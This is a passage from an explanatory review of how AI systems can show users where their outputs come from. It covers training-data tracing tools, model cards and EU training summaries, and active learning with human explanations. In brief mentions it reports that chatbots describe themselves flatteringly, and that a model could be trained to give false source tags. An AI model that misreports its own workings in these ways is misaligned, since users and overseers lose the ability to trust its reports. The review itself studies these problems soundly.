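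Readings of a model's internal activity can also be wrong. Karny and colleagues warn that a display showing low toxicity while the model behaves toxically would mislead users. They tested their trait scores on prompts written to produce different levels of each trait, and the scores followed the intended levels closely, but real conversations may be less clear-cut. Asking the chatbot to confirm a reading wouldn't help much, because models tend to describe themselves flatteringly.

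Small samples can be falsely reassuring too. Suppose the firm tests 300 matched pairs of applications and the chatbot makes different decisions in 30 of them, 15 favouring the man and 15 favouring the woman. The measured gap is zero, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3.6 points in favour of men to 3.6 points in favour of women. Recruiters who see only "no gender bias found" can't tell that a gap of three points is still quite possible. The display should show them the interval, the number of pairs, the prompt used in the test and the groups that the firm hasn't tested.

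## Showing users where a model's answers come from in its training

Even a precise measurement of a chatbot's bias doesn't show where the bias came from. Training-data tracing tries to find the source by linking a model's output to documents in its training data. Developers can also describe the training data as a whole, in a single document that doesn't change from answer to answer.

### Matching an answer to training documents

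Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, present a tool that searches the full training data of three OLMo models. The Allen Institute for AI develops these models and gives the public access to the data. For the model OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, the data come to 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, from every stage of training. After the model has answered, the tool works in five steps:

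1. It finds every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data and isn't part of a longer match. A match can't run past the end of a sentence or line, or begin or end in the middle of a word.
2. It keeps the rarest matches, up to about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.
3. It retrieves up to ten documents for each match, picking ten at random if there are more.
4. It joins overlapping matches into one highlighted passage, and excerpts from the same document into one entry.
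5. It ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that rewards distinctive words shared with the user's question and the model's answer, and shows them beside the answer.

Comparing every stretch of an answer with trillions of tokens would take far too long, so the tool uses an index that lists every position in the training data, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find the longest match starting at a given word, the tool looks up where the answer from that word onwards would fall in this order. The lookup takes about 40 steps, and the longest match must start at one of the two neighbouring entries.

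In the second step, the program measures how rare a match is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens:

rarity score = p(1) × p(2) × … × p(n)

Here p(1) is the first token's share of the training data, p(2) is the second token's share, and so on. A lower score means a rarer match. Four common tokens that each make up 2 per cent of the data score 0.00000016. Two rare tokens that each occur once in every 100,000 tokens score 0.0000000001, so the program would choose this match even though it is shorter.

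On 98 conversations, with answers averaging 458 tokens, the search took 4.46 seconds. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the documents' relevance from 0 to 3. For a question about the symptoms of breast cancer, a page about brain cancer would get 0 and a page about a symptom specific to breast cancer would get 3. The top document scored 1.82 on average and the top five 1.50. Of the top documents, 63 per cent scored 2 or 3, and the rest were too broad or about something else. A human expert rated only an earlier version of the tool. The researchers then tuned it using GPT-4o's ratings, so the final scores may be slightly too high.

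Liu and colleagues suggest three uses. The first is checking facts. When OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, a user could open a matching document, find its web address and judge whether the source was reliable. The second is checking whether a phrase that seems original is new. OLMo wrote a story in the style of Tolkien that included the words "I'm going on an adventure", which also appeared in fan fiction about hobbits. The third is studying how a model learned mathematics. One step in OLMo's correct answer to a competition problem appeared word for word in the examples from the last stage of training.

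Links to sources reduced over-reliance in an experiment described earlier, but Liu and colleagues didn't test whether OLMoTrace does the same. The training documents it shows can also contain the same mistakes as the model's answer, because the model may have learned a false claim from a web page.

### Why a match doesn't establish a cause

Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the documents as causes of the answer, or as evidence that it is true. Suppose the chatbot writes that an applicant's employment gap "raised concerns about continuity", and a tracing tool finds those words on a career-advice page. The model may have learned to write such sentences from thousands of pages with different wording. Or it may have taken the phrase from career advice but learned from its raters to give the low mark. A search for identical wording can't find a document that influenced the mark but shares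 no words with the answer.

*LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) points out that joining overlapping matches can produce a passage that never appears in full in the training data, so even highlighted text can mislead users. If one document contains "raised concerns about continuity" and another contains "about continuity of service", a user could see "raised concerns about continuity of service" highlighted even though no document contains the whole phrase.

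A developer could find out whether a document influenced an answer by retraining the model without it and comparing the results, but this would be extremely expensive for a large model. Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining, but Liu and colleagues think they require too much computation for trillions of tokens.

Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested how closely a model follows its data even when the exact text is there. The comparison uses the frequency of each continuation:

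frequency = times the text occurs with this next token / times the text occurs

If a phrase occurs 100 times in the training data and "1962" comes next in 80 of them, a model that had simply memorised the data would give "1962" a probability of 80 per cent. Izzo used the Pythia models, which have up to 12 billion parameters and publicly available training data. For 20 per cent of the test texts, the model's probabilities were within about half a percentage point of the frequencies in the training data. For many others, including some common texts with many possible continuations, the two were far apart. The 20 per cent doesn't apply to ordinary text, because Izzo deliberately sampled texts that differed in length and in how often they occur.

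Izzo also compared models trained on the same data but in different orders and from different random starting values. Their predictions differed too, though less for larger models. A developer who retrained a model without one document would therefore need several training runs to separate the document's effect from chance.

### Tracing thousands of answers

One match is weak evidence, but matches for thousands of answers can show which parts of the training data most resemble a model's output. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tried this with moral judgements. They asked OLMo-2-32B questions such as whether an excuse was reasonable, and requested its reasoning, an explanation and a decision. In 26,382 English answers, only about 3.1 per cent of the tokens belonged to matches. Of these, 86 per cent were in the reasoning, 12 per cent in the explanation and about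 1 per cent in the decision. The overlap was the same for correct and incorrect judgements.

Farid and colleagues conclude that the model generalises from its training data instead of reproducing memorised judgements. This is plausible, but the figures support it less strongly than they seem to. OLMoTrace keeps only the rarest matches, so 3.1 per cent is the minimum share of the text that also occurs in the training data. A decision is also much shorter than the reasoning before it, so it would contain few of the matched tokens even if the model had copied it.

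For English answers, 96.4 per cent of the retrieved documents came from pre-training and 2.8 per cent from the last stage, in which developers train the model on instructions and preferences. That stage accounts for only about 0.05 per cent of all the training documents, so its share of the retrieved documents was about 50 times its share of the data. Discussing a similar pattern in other languages, Farid and colleagues suggest that these later documents may be written more like the model's explanations. If so, the retrieved documents would show where the model learned to write this way, but not where it learned its moral views.

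The sources also varied by language. More than 90 per cent of the documents for English answers came from one large web crawl, compared with 18 per cent for Russian. Yet when the researchers analysed another model, Qwen3.5-27B, they found similar patterns of reasoning across languages. OLMo learned mostly from English. Figures such as the one for Russian are rough because the researchers traced only 970 answers across the five other languages, apart from 6,072 Chinese answers to another set of questions.

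Small changes in wording are a particular problem with code, because programmers and models often rename variables. Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, cut fragments from known files and replaced some of the frequently repeated words with random strings. They then tested whether OLMoTrace could find the original among 100,000 pieces of code. Their own tool, HST, first finds 100 pieces with a similar structure and then compares short sequences of characters, so a fragment can still match after one name changes. Each fragment scores 1 if the original comes first in the results, 1/2 if it comes second, and so on. The table shows the average scores as percentages.

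| Length of fragment | OLMoTrace | HST |
|---|---|---|
| 7 tokens | 26.1 | 10.5 |
| 15 tokens | 31.4 | 35.0 |
| 30 tokens | 39.2 | 68.9 |
| 60 tokens | 44.3 | 89.6 |
| 120 tokens | 53.4 | 95.4 |
| 480 tokens | 67.3 | 99.3 |

A very short fragment rarely contains a renamed variable, so OLMoTrace can match all of it. In a longer fragment, each new name breaks the match into shorter pieces that may occur in many other files. The comparison may favour HST, whose scores appear to come from a mixture of renamed and unchanged fragments, but the gap at 60 tokens is very large. Gurioli and colleagues knew the correct source because they took the fragments from it. When a model generates the code, a similar file might be the source, or the model might have learned the same pattern from hundreds of others.

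### Training a model to name its sources

A developer could instead train the model to report which dataset an answer comes from. Mo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DEBUGLM*, gave each training dataset its own tag and had the model learn every example in two forms. The ordinary form is a question and its answer. The other has a special marker before the question and the dataset's tag after the answer. Training reduces the sum of two losses, which measure how badly the model predicts each form:

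total loss = loss on the answer + β × loss on the answer and tag

The setting β determines how much weight the tags get. After training, users see ordinary answers, while developers can add the marker to get a tag as well.

Mo and colleagues tested DebugLM on two models with 8 billion parameters and five datasets, which covered invented authors, medical questions, common misconceptions, safety and dangerous knowledge. On questions the models hadn't seen in training, the tag matched the right dataset 95.9 per cent of the time for Llama 3 and 95.7 per cent for Qwen 3. Accuracy was lowest on common misconceptions, at 84.8 and 90.2 per cent.

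These figures show that the models can match a question to the dataset it resembles, but not that they can identify what caused an answer. A tag counted as correct if it named the dataset the question came from. Mo and colleagues also trained a separate, smaller model to classify the answers. It did slightly better, at 98.0 and 98.6 per cent, without access to the workings of the model that wrote them. The five subjects are easy to tell apart, and both original models had probably learned a good deal about medicine before they were trained on the medical dataset.

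Another experiment used questions that needed facts from two sources. DebugLM named both sources within ten attempts for more than 99 per cent of the questions, though the scoring didn't penalise extra, wrong tags. But the models answered only 30 and 21 per cent of these questions correctly. Evidently they could identify the relevant sources without having learned to combine the information in them.

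DebugLM has an advantage when an answer is too short for text matching. When models had to reply with a single letter, methods that compared the reply with the training data failed, but DebugLM still worked well because it could use the question, which contained most of the clues. Developers can also use a tag to make the model refuse questions related to one dataset. This worked almost every time and rarely affected questions related to other datasets.

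The firm would learn little about its chatbot's bias from a tag for a whole dataset. If the model linked an applicant's low mark to "recruitment forums", the firm would still need to know how people on the forums discussed women and how often the forums affected the marks. Mo and colleagues used finer tags, including one for each of 199 invented authors, but leave open whether the method would work with millions of overlapping sources. They also warn that someone could deliberately train a model to give false tags.

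### Why outsiders can rarely trace an answer

A developer has to build DebugLM into a model during training, so nobody can add it to a finished chatbot. OLMoTrace works with finished models but needs all their training data. With only part of the data, a user who found no match couldn't tell whether the phrase was new or came from a missing document. Even if the user found a match, the missing data might contain a closer one.

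Most leading developers don't publish their training data. They could still run a tool like OLMoTrace on their own computers and show users only the matching excerpts. But Liu and colleagues point out that tracing can expose copyrighted text, personal information and offensive material. A developer would therefore have to decide which excerpts to withhold, and users would have to trust that the selection wasn't misleading.

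### Documents about the whole model

Users who cannot see a model's training data depend on what developers write about it. According to *Blueprints of Trust* (2025), a model card documents a single model, while a system card covers the wider system in which people use it. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found model cards for 67 per cent of the models on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. The median card was about 238 words long, and popular models tend to have longer ones. *Learning From the Best* (2026) examined 18 cards for popular models, and 12 had sections on intended use, limitations, risks or misuse. Much of the other material was for practitioners who wanted to run or cite the model.

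Leading developers' system cards are far longer but contain little about training data. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the data in one sentence about "diverse datasets" and filtering, then briefly explains how the model learned to reason. Anthropic describes the data for Claude Fable 5 as a "proprietary mix" of public information from the internet, public and private datasets, and synthetic data (text generated by AI models). OpenAI's card covers tests of the model's behaviour in much more detail, so readers can learn more from it about some typical failures than about where those failures came from.

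The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using an official template. The obligation began in August 2025 for new models, and enforcement began a year later. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the summaries should help people with legitimate interests, such as copyright holders, exercise their rights.

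OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists web pages, licensed material, conversations from users whose settings allow it, synthetic data from earlier GPT models, and examples that professionals wrote. The table compares this summary with what Liu and colleagues report about OLMo.

| Information | OLMo-2-32B-Instruct | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | 4.6 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
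| Public datasets | Named and open to search | Common Crawl, with a general description of others |
| Websites | Addresses for most pre-training documents | Categories, such as legal and government resources |
| Training stages | Amount of data in each of three stages | No breakdown |

Common Crawl is a very large, regularly updated collection of web pages, and OpenAI doesn't say which version it used. The applicant could learn from the summary that GPT-6 Astra's training data included web pages, but not whether those pages included a particular recruitment forum or how much weight OpenAI gave them.

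For *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) searched for public summaries of training content in January 2026 and found none from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They developed 242 checks and applied them to five documents from Microsoft and other developers. The summary for Apertus, an open Swiss model, scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Microsoft's document for Phi-4 scored lowest, with 33 and 25 per cent, though Microsoft hadn't explicitly presented it as the required summary.

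Many more developers have since complied. By early December 2026, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker that uses the same method, listed 80 summaries and 46 models that seemed to need one but had none. GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Claude Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+, and Apertus got an A and an A+. The lab's August review, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), reported that the summaries were very hard to find and that no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled.

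### Whether ordinary users understand the documents

Researchers who study AI regulation assigned the usefulness grades, and a summary could get an A+ even if no ordinary user had read it. There is little direct evidence about ordinary users. In *Impact Assessment Card* (2025), 70 per cent of ordinary participants preferred a short card about the risks and benefits of an AI system to a longer report. This suggests that length and layout matter, but the study didn't test model cards or training-data summaries.

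*Evaluation Cards* (2026) describes a display of test results that starts in plain language and offers a technical version for researchers. If the technical record lacks details of the test prompts, the plain version reads "How this model was prompted during testing is not documented." People interviewed about the display generally liked it, and one said it saved a lot of time. But their opinions don't show whether an ordinary user would understand what the missing details could change.

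Researchers could test understanding by giving people a summary and asking what they can and can't infer from it, as Xuan and colleagues did with explanations of disease predictions. For example, they could ask whether a chatbot trained partly on recruitment forums must have learned its view of employment gaps from them. The correct answer would be that nobody can tell from the summary. Participants in Xuan and colleagues' experiment found this kind of answer the hardest to recognise.

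## How human-written explanations enter an active-learning loop

Annotators, the people who label examples for training, help create a chatbot's training data, whereas users can only read about the data after developers have chosen it. Some systems also ask annotators to explain their labels, so these explanations go from people to the model. For example, a recruiter gives a reason for one decision about an application, and the developer hopes it will improve the model's decisions about many others.

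### Choosing what people label

Suppose the firm has 9,000 old applications and wants to train its own small model to sort new ones into "interview" and "reject". Labelling all of them would take recruiters weeks, so the firm could use active learning and have them label only the applications an algorithm chooses. *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (Romberg, Schröder and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual cycle. A selector picks a small batch, people label it, and the model trains again with the new labels. The cycle repeats until it meets a stopping condition, which in practice is most often the end of the budget.

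The most common selector, uncertainty sampling, picks the examples for which the model's predictions are least certain. If the model gives three applicants a 95, 52 and 10 per cent probability of deserving an interview, the selector picks the second, because labels for the other two would probably confirm the model's predictions. However, the selector also passes over examples where the model is confident but wrong.

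Romberg and colleagues surveyed 144 people who work on language technology. Respondents described 33 recent projects with human annotators, and only two used models with a billion parameters or more. Most practical experience of active learning therefore comes from models far smaller than current chatbots. They considered 91 per cent of the projects successful, but thought active learning had been effective in only 67 per cent.

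Uncertainty sampling selects difficult cases for labelling, so the model's error rate on the labelled examples would probably be higher than its rate on ordinary applications. The firm would need a separate, randomly chosen set of applications to find out how the model behaves in general.

### What a reason adds to a label

An annotator reads a whole example to produce a yes-or-no label, which contains at most one bit of information. Writing down the reason takes more time but no more reading. *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations* (Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues, 2018) found that people took about as long to give 30 labels with explanations as 60 without. Explanations are therefore worth collecting if one explained label improves the model more than two plain ones.

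Yao, Jindal and colleagues (*Beyond Labels*, 2023) designed an active-learning system that uses human-written explanations both to train a model and to choose the next examples. They tested it on e-SNLI, a public collection of about 569,000 sentence pairs. The task is to decide whether the first sentence implies the second (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). For example, the pair "A man playing an electric guitar on stage" and "A man is performing for cash" is labeled neutral, and the annotator's explanation is "It is unknown if the man is performing for cash."

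Each round has five steps:

1. The selector picks a few unlabelled pairs.
2. Annotators give each pair a label and an explanation.
3. An explanation model learns to write similar explanations. It sees the two sentences and the three possible labels, but not which label is right.
4. The explanation model writes its own explanation for each of these pairs. A second model, the prediction model, learns to give the annotator's label from the sentences and the generated explanation.
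5. People can review the system's labels and explanations for pairs that nobody has labelled yet, and then start the next round.

The prediction model trains on generated explanations because it will have no human-written ones when it is in use. Both models start as copies of T5-base, a small language model.

Yao and colleagues intend the generated explanations to support the predictions faithfully. Generating the explanation before the label helps, but the prediction model also receives the original sentences, so it could learn to ignore the explanation. To rule this out, a researcher would have to change only the explanation and see whether the label changed.

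### How the selector scores an example

The selector compares the text of each unlabelled example with every explanation that annotators have written so far:

score(i) = [sim(text i, explanation 1) + … + sim(text i, explanation n)] / n

Here n is the number of explanations, and sim is a separate language model's measure of how close two texts are in meaning. Suppose annotators have written two explanations, "A man cannot sleep while he plays the guitar" and "Nobody knows whether the singers are paid". The table gives invented similarities for three new pairs.

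| Unlabelled pair | Similarity to the guitar explanation | Similarity to the singers explanation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A choir sings in a church. / The choir is earning money. | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| A woman plays the violin. / The woman is asleep. | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.40 |
| A dog runs through snow. / An animal is outdoors. | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.05 |

The selector ranks the examples by score and picks from the ranking at equal intervals. If annotators had time for only two of these pairs, the selector could pick the choir pair and the dog pair. Annotators could explain the choir pair with a reason much like one they have already given, but they would need a new reason for the dog pair. In the first round there are no explanations, so the selector compares each text with the other unlabelled texts.

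This method takes little compute because it doesn't run the model on every unlabelled example, but that also means it can't identify the model's mistakes. Averaging also gives a pair with similarities of 0.8 and 0 the same score as one with 0.4 and 0.4, although only the first closely resembles an earlier explanation.

### A simulation without annotators

In the main experiment, the labels and explanations were already in e-SNLI, and the program revealed them when a selector picked an example. Nobody wrote or reviewed anything while the experiment ran. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) calls this standard practice in research on active learning. This setup let Yao and colleagues repeat the experiment 80 times, but it can't show how the work would affect real annotators.

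In each trial, four selectors chose from the same 9,000 pairs. They picked 9 pairs in each of 20 rounds (180 in total) in one setting, and 30 pairs in each of 15 rounds (450 in total) in the other. After every round, the researchers tested the system on 900 other pairs.

The selector that used explanations did better than the other three. With it, the system reached an average accuracy of about 55 per cent after 180 examples and 72 per cent after 450, compared with 33 per cent for random guessing and 87 per cent for training on the full collection. The selector that compared texts only with other texts and the one that picked the examples with the least confident predictions both did better than random selection. On ECQA, a set of common-sense questions, the selector that used explanations again did best, but the text-only selector was no better than random selection.

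A real project would probably gain less, because the selectors took equal numbers of entailment, neutral and contradiction pairs in every round, which requires knowing the labels in advance. The models also learned from human explanations with every selector, and none was trained on labels alone, so the experiment shows that explanations help to choose examples, but not that they are worth collecting. If Hancock and colleagues' time estimate holds here, annotators could label about 360 examples in the time they take to label and explain 180, so a fair test would compare those two sets.

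### What three raters thought

Yao and colleagues also had three people rate the system's output after it had trained on 180 examples. The raters compared it with the human labels and explanations in e-SNLI, and with the output of a baseline, a single T5 model that had trained on the same examples and wrote the label and explanation together. The raters didn't know which source was which. The table shows how many of 90 ratings were "yes".

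| Question | Human | Yao and colleagues' system | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the label correct? | 83 | 64 | 42 |
| Is the explanation a correct statement? | 86 | 68 | 67 |
| Does the explanation help you understand the label? | 87 | 48 | 51 |
| Would you trust and use this AI? | 78 | 35 | 21 |

The paper gives a p-value below 0.01 for the difference in trust between the two systems, but its calculation assumes the baseline's 21 has no sampling error. An ordinary comparison of 35 and 21 out of 90 gives a p-value of about 0.02. Even that is too low, because the 90 ratings came from only three people.

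The new system's labels were correct much more often, which is probably the main reason the raters trusted it more. They rated the two systems' explanations almost the same. Accuracy is a sensible reason to prefer a system, but the ratings don't show whether the raters had learned which kinds of sentence it got wrong.

### Explanations that a larger model writes

Yao and colleagues then replaced their explanation model with FLAN-T5-XL, a larger language model that needed no human explanations. The system became significantly more accurate on e-SNLI and ECQA. They warn that FLAN-T5-XL had been trained on both datasets, and that such models may struggle with complex specialist tasks, where experts may still be necessary. *Human Still Wins over LLM* (2023) likewise points out that language models had mostly outperformed human annotators on tasks that require little specialist knowledge.

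More recent work supports the result but does not settle the doubt. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) put worked examples with explanations into the prompts of four models. On classification tasks, explanations from another language model were competitive with human ones. But the human explanations again included those from e-SNLI and ECQA, and the language model was given the correct label before it wrote each explanation. Someone still has to supply that label, which may be the hard part of a specialist task.

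### Turning reasons into rules

A written reason can serve as a model for other explanations, and it can also be converted into a rule that labels new examples automatically. Hancock and colleagues' system, BabbleLabble, does the latter. In one task, annotators read news sentences and decided whether two named people were married. One annotator answered yes because "her husband" appeared within three words of the second name. A program with about 200 grammar templates turns this reason into a rule that answers yes for any sentence that meets the condition and otherwise gives no answer.

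The program often misreads a sentence, so it generates several candidate rules and filters them. It discards any rule that gives the wrong label to the example it came from, gives every example the same label, or duplicates another rule. From 30 explanations about couples, it generated 156 candidates, 10 per cent of which were correct readings. Filtering left 19, of which 84 per cent were correct.

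The remaining rules then label thousands of unlabelled sentences. When the rules disagree, the program gives more weight to those that usually agree with the others. An ordinary classifier then trains on these imperfect labels and can pick up patterns that no annotator mentioned. The table shows the classifier's F1 score out of 100, which combines the share of true cases it finds with the share of its positive answers that are right.

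| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | 300 labels | 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Married couples in the news | 50.1 | 15.9 | 17.2 | 22.8 |
| Chemicals that cause diseases | 42.3 | 32.6 | 37.5 | 41.9 |
| Enzymes (kinases) that act on proteins | 47.3 | 42.1 | 51.0 | 57.6 |

Annotators spent about the same time on the first two columns, and explanations gave better results in all three tasks. The advantage varied greatly. For couples, even 3,000 labels gave only 41.8. Explanations probably did so well there because a few phrases, such as "her husband", identify many marriages. For proteins, 300 labels were enough to beat the explanations. The disease task is a weaker test because someone wrote its explanations by translating existing computer rules into English.

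BabbleLabble gives each reason a definite set of other cases to which it applies, which chatbots' self-explanations usually lack. Researchers can therefore check how well a reason generalises. An annotator can explain one case correctly and still give a poor rule for other cases. For example, one rule labelled two people as married if "husband" came right before the first person's name. It was correct for its own example but had an accuracy of only 13.6 per cent. When Hancock and colleagues changed "first" to "second", the accuracy rose to 66.2 per cent.

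BabbleLabble is not an active-learning system, because no algorithm chose the examples that people explained. An algorithm that picked sentences no rule covers yet could presumably make it more efficient.

### Asking how two classes differ

*ALICE* (Liang, Zou and Yu, 2020), an image-classification system, asks experts for general statements from the start, so it doesn't have to turn an explanation of one example into a rule. In each round, it finds the pairs of classes that the model represents as most similar and asks an expert how to tell each pair apart. For ring-billed and California gulls, the expert answered that the ring-billed gull has a black ring near the tip of its bill, while the California gull has a red spot there.

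The system extracts only the word "bill" and makes no use of the rings or spots. It crops the bill out of every training image of the two species, then trains a small extra classifier for that pair on the whole images and the enlarged crops. When the main classifier identifies a bird as one of the two gulls, the extra classifier determines which one it is.

Liang and colleagues tested this on 25 bird species with 15 training images each. The expert, an amateur birdwatcher, consulted a field guide. After four rounds of three questions, accuracy had risen from 59.5 to 76.1 per cent. Adding another 375 labelled images instead raised it to 75.9 per cent, so each of the 12 explanations improved accuracy about as much as 30 labelled images, on average.

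That comparison makes the explanations look slightly better than they were, because the cropping relied on existing annotations of where each bird's bill, eyes and other parts were, which someone also had to make. The choice of questions mattered a great deal. When the system picked pairs of species at random, accuracy fell to 42.7 per cent, well below the starting point, because the system had reorganised itself around distinctions that weren't causing the errors.

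### A classifier that scores its own explanations

In the systems above, people give reasons to the model. Luo, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *XAL*, have the model write a reason for each unlabelled example and use it to decide what people should label next. An example is a good candidate if the model is unsure of the label or finds its own explanation implausible:

selection score = (λ × implausibility + uncertainty) / (1 + λ)

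Both quantities are on a common scale across all unlabelled examples. An explanation is implausible if the model gives its words a low average probability. Luo and colleagues set λ to 0.5, so uncertainty counts twice as much as implausibility.

The model learns what a plausible explanation looks like from good and bad examples. People supply only the labels, and ChatGPT writes a reasonable explanation when given the correct label and an unreasonable one when given a wrong label. Training then rewards the model for ranking the reasonable explanation above the unreasonable one.

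Luo and colleagues compared XAL with nine other methods of choosing examples to label, on six text tasks. With 500 labels, XAL scored highest on all six. On restaurant reviews its F1 score was 74.0, and the next best was 71.8. Uncertainty sampling scored 71.2 alone and 73.0 when the model also trained on explanations, so on this task more of the gain came from training on explanations than from using them to choose examples. In a task similar to e-SNLI, XAL needed 133 labels on average to reach 90 per cent of the performance possible with all the data, compared with 256 for the best competitor.

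The classifier did worse when three doctoral students wrote the explanations for the restaurant reviews than when ChatGPT wrote them. Luo and colleagues suggest this was because the students' styles were inconsistent. But the students also relabelled the examples, so the explanations may not be the cause.

XAL's explanations don't determine its classifier's decisions, since the classifier can produce a label with the explanation-writing part switched off. They are easy to mistake for faithful explanations because people who saw only an explanation could work out the classifier's label in at least 94 per cent of cases on every task. Luo and colleagues also found an explanation that supported the right label with a wrong reason.

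### Correcting a chatbot through its prompt

All these methods train a model, which a firm that rents a chatbot usually can't do. *FLEx*, published in January 2026, instead puts people's explanations into the prompt. Avsian, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *FLEx*, use the following procedure:

1. The model answers questions with known answers, and a program collects the wrong responses.
2. The program groups the errors according to the model's internal activity and picks the most typical one from each group.
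3. An annotator writes a correction, and the model tries again with the correction in view. If it still fails, the annotator rewrites the correction. After several failures, they move on to another error from the same group.
4. GPT-4o mini turns the successful corrections into 50 candidate summaries. The program keeps the one that changes the model's internal activity most like the corrections did, with more weight on the larger groups.
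5. The program adds this summary, about 160 tokens long, to every later prompt.

One question described 88 dogs in a park. Twelve were running, half of them were playing with toys, a quarter were barking, and the model had to work out how many were doing nothing. The model took half and a quarter of the 12 running dogs and answered 67. The annotator explained that both fractions referred to all 88 dogs, and the model then gave the correct answer, 10.

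This is active learning only in a loose sense. An algorithm chooses which examples people work on, but there is only one round and the model's weights never change. The groups of errors resemble the failure patterns that other researchers have tried to teach to users, but here the aim is to teach the model instead.

Avsian and colleagues tested 11 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Each needed only 4 to 11 corrections per benchmark. CounterBench tests reasoning about what would have happened under different conditions, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and ReasonIF tests whether models follow instructions about the form of their reasoning. The table shows the average change in percentage points, compared with asking the model to reason step by step.

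| Version | CounterBench | GSM8K | ReasonIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | +8.7 | +1.5 | +11.8 |
| Errors picked at random | +3.5 | −5.7 | +2.6 |
| GPT-4o mini's explanations, without checking | −2.5 | −8.3 | −0.5 |
| Correct solutions instead of explanations | +0.3 | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Corrections without a summary | +2.2 | −6.0 | −2.3 |

The full method worked best on errors that come from misunderstanding an instruction, raising Qwen 14B's score on ReasonIF from 71.3 to 95.0 per cent. In mathematics, the simpler technique of having the model answer each question five times and taking the majority answer did better on average, adding 3.6 points.

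Avsian and colleagues attribute the gains partly to checking that each correction works. The third row of the table doesn't quite establish this, because the unchecked explanations came from GPT-4o mini and the checked ones from people, so the difference could come from who wrote them or from the checking. Testing unchecked human corrections would separate the two. The averages for mathematics also depend heavily on the smallest models. With errors picked at random, almost the entire drop came from the two smallest Qwen models, one of which fell from 24.8 to 1.4 per cent. Most of the larger models improved slightly.

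The effort the method requires is also hard to judge, because Avsian and colleagues don't report who the annotators were, how long they spent on each correction or how many corrections they abandoned. A firm would also need a set of questions with known answers before it could start.

A FLEx summary can improve a model without describing that model's errors particularly well. For example, one summary for CounterBench included a reminder that when either of two causes is enough, removing one may change nothing. This doesn't necessarily mean that the model often gets such questions wrong. Avsian and colleagues tested how specific the summaries are by giving Qwen 7B the ones written from the other models' errors. On CounterBench, nearly all of them helped, though less than its own. On ReasonIF, Qwen 7B's own summary raised its score by 21.4 points, while the one from Qwen 14B raised it by 33.0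 and the one from Qwen 72B lowered it by 24.3.

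## What happens to the people who explain and correct a model

A recruiter who spends a week correcting the firm's model sees hundreds of its answers and might learn a lot about how it behaves. The studies of FLEx, Yao's active-learning system and similar methods mostly measured how much the model improved. A few other studies have examined how this work affects the people who do it and how useful their explanations are.

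### Teaching a model while reading its explanations

In *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)* (Ghai, Liao and colleagues, 2020), people trained a logistic regression model to predict whether someone earned more than $80,000 a year from features such as age, education and occupation. The study is unrelated to Luo and colleagues' XAL. At each step, the model selected the person whose income prediction was least certain, received a label and retrained immediately.

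The researchers divided 36 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk into three groups of 12. One group saw only the person's details and gave a label. Another also saw the model's prediction and judged whether it was right. The last group saw the prediction with a feature attribution, in the form of a bar chart showing the five most influential features and the model's starting tendency towards a low income. Everyone first practised on 20 cases with known answers, then labelled 20 cases for an early model, which had started from two labelled examples, and 20 for a late model, which had already learned from 200 more.

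| | Details only | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early model: accuracy after 20 labels | 67.0% | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Early model: participants' labels that were correct | 66.7% | 62.1% | 63.3% |
| Early model: labels that agreed with the prediction | 55.0% | 58.3% | 62.9% |
| Late model: accuracy after 20 labels | 80.4% | 80.8% | 80.3% |
| Late model: participants' labels that were correct | 54.2% | 58.8% | 55.0% |
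| Late model: labels that agreed with the prediction | 47.9% | 55.8% | 60.0% |

Explanations did not help the model learn. The early model gained 12 to 14 percentage points in every group, and the late model gained almost nothing, with no significant differences between groups.

Explanations did affect trust. On a five-point scale, people who saw them rated their trust in putting the model to use at 2.42 for the early model and 2.99 for the late one. People who saw only the details gave 3.14 and 3.00, so they trusted the early model slightly more, even though it was worse. Ghai and colleagues describe the effect of explanations as better-calibrated trust. That is fair, but the explanations worked by lowering trust in the early model, not by raising trust in the late one above the other group's level.

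Explanations also had drawbacks. People who had done badly in the practice cases agreed more with the model's wrong predictions when they saw explanations than when they saw the prediction alone. People who had done well gave better labels when they saw explanations. Perceived workload rose from 2.08 to 3.00 for the early model and from 2.25 to 3.14 for the late one, though the increase was clear only among people with some experience of AI. Satisfaction fell among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. With 12 people per group and many possible interactions to test, some of these differences between kinds of people could easily be due to chance.

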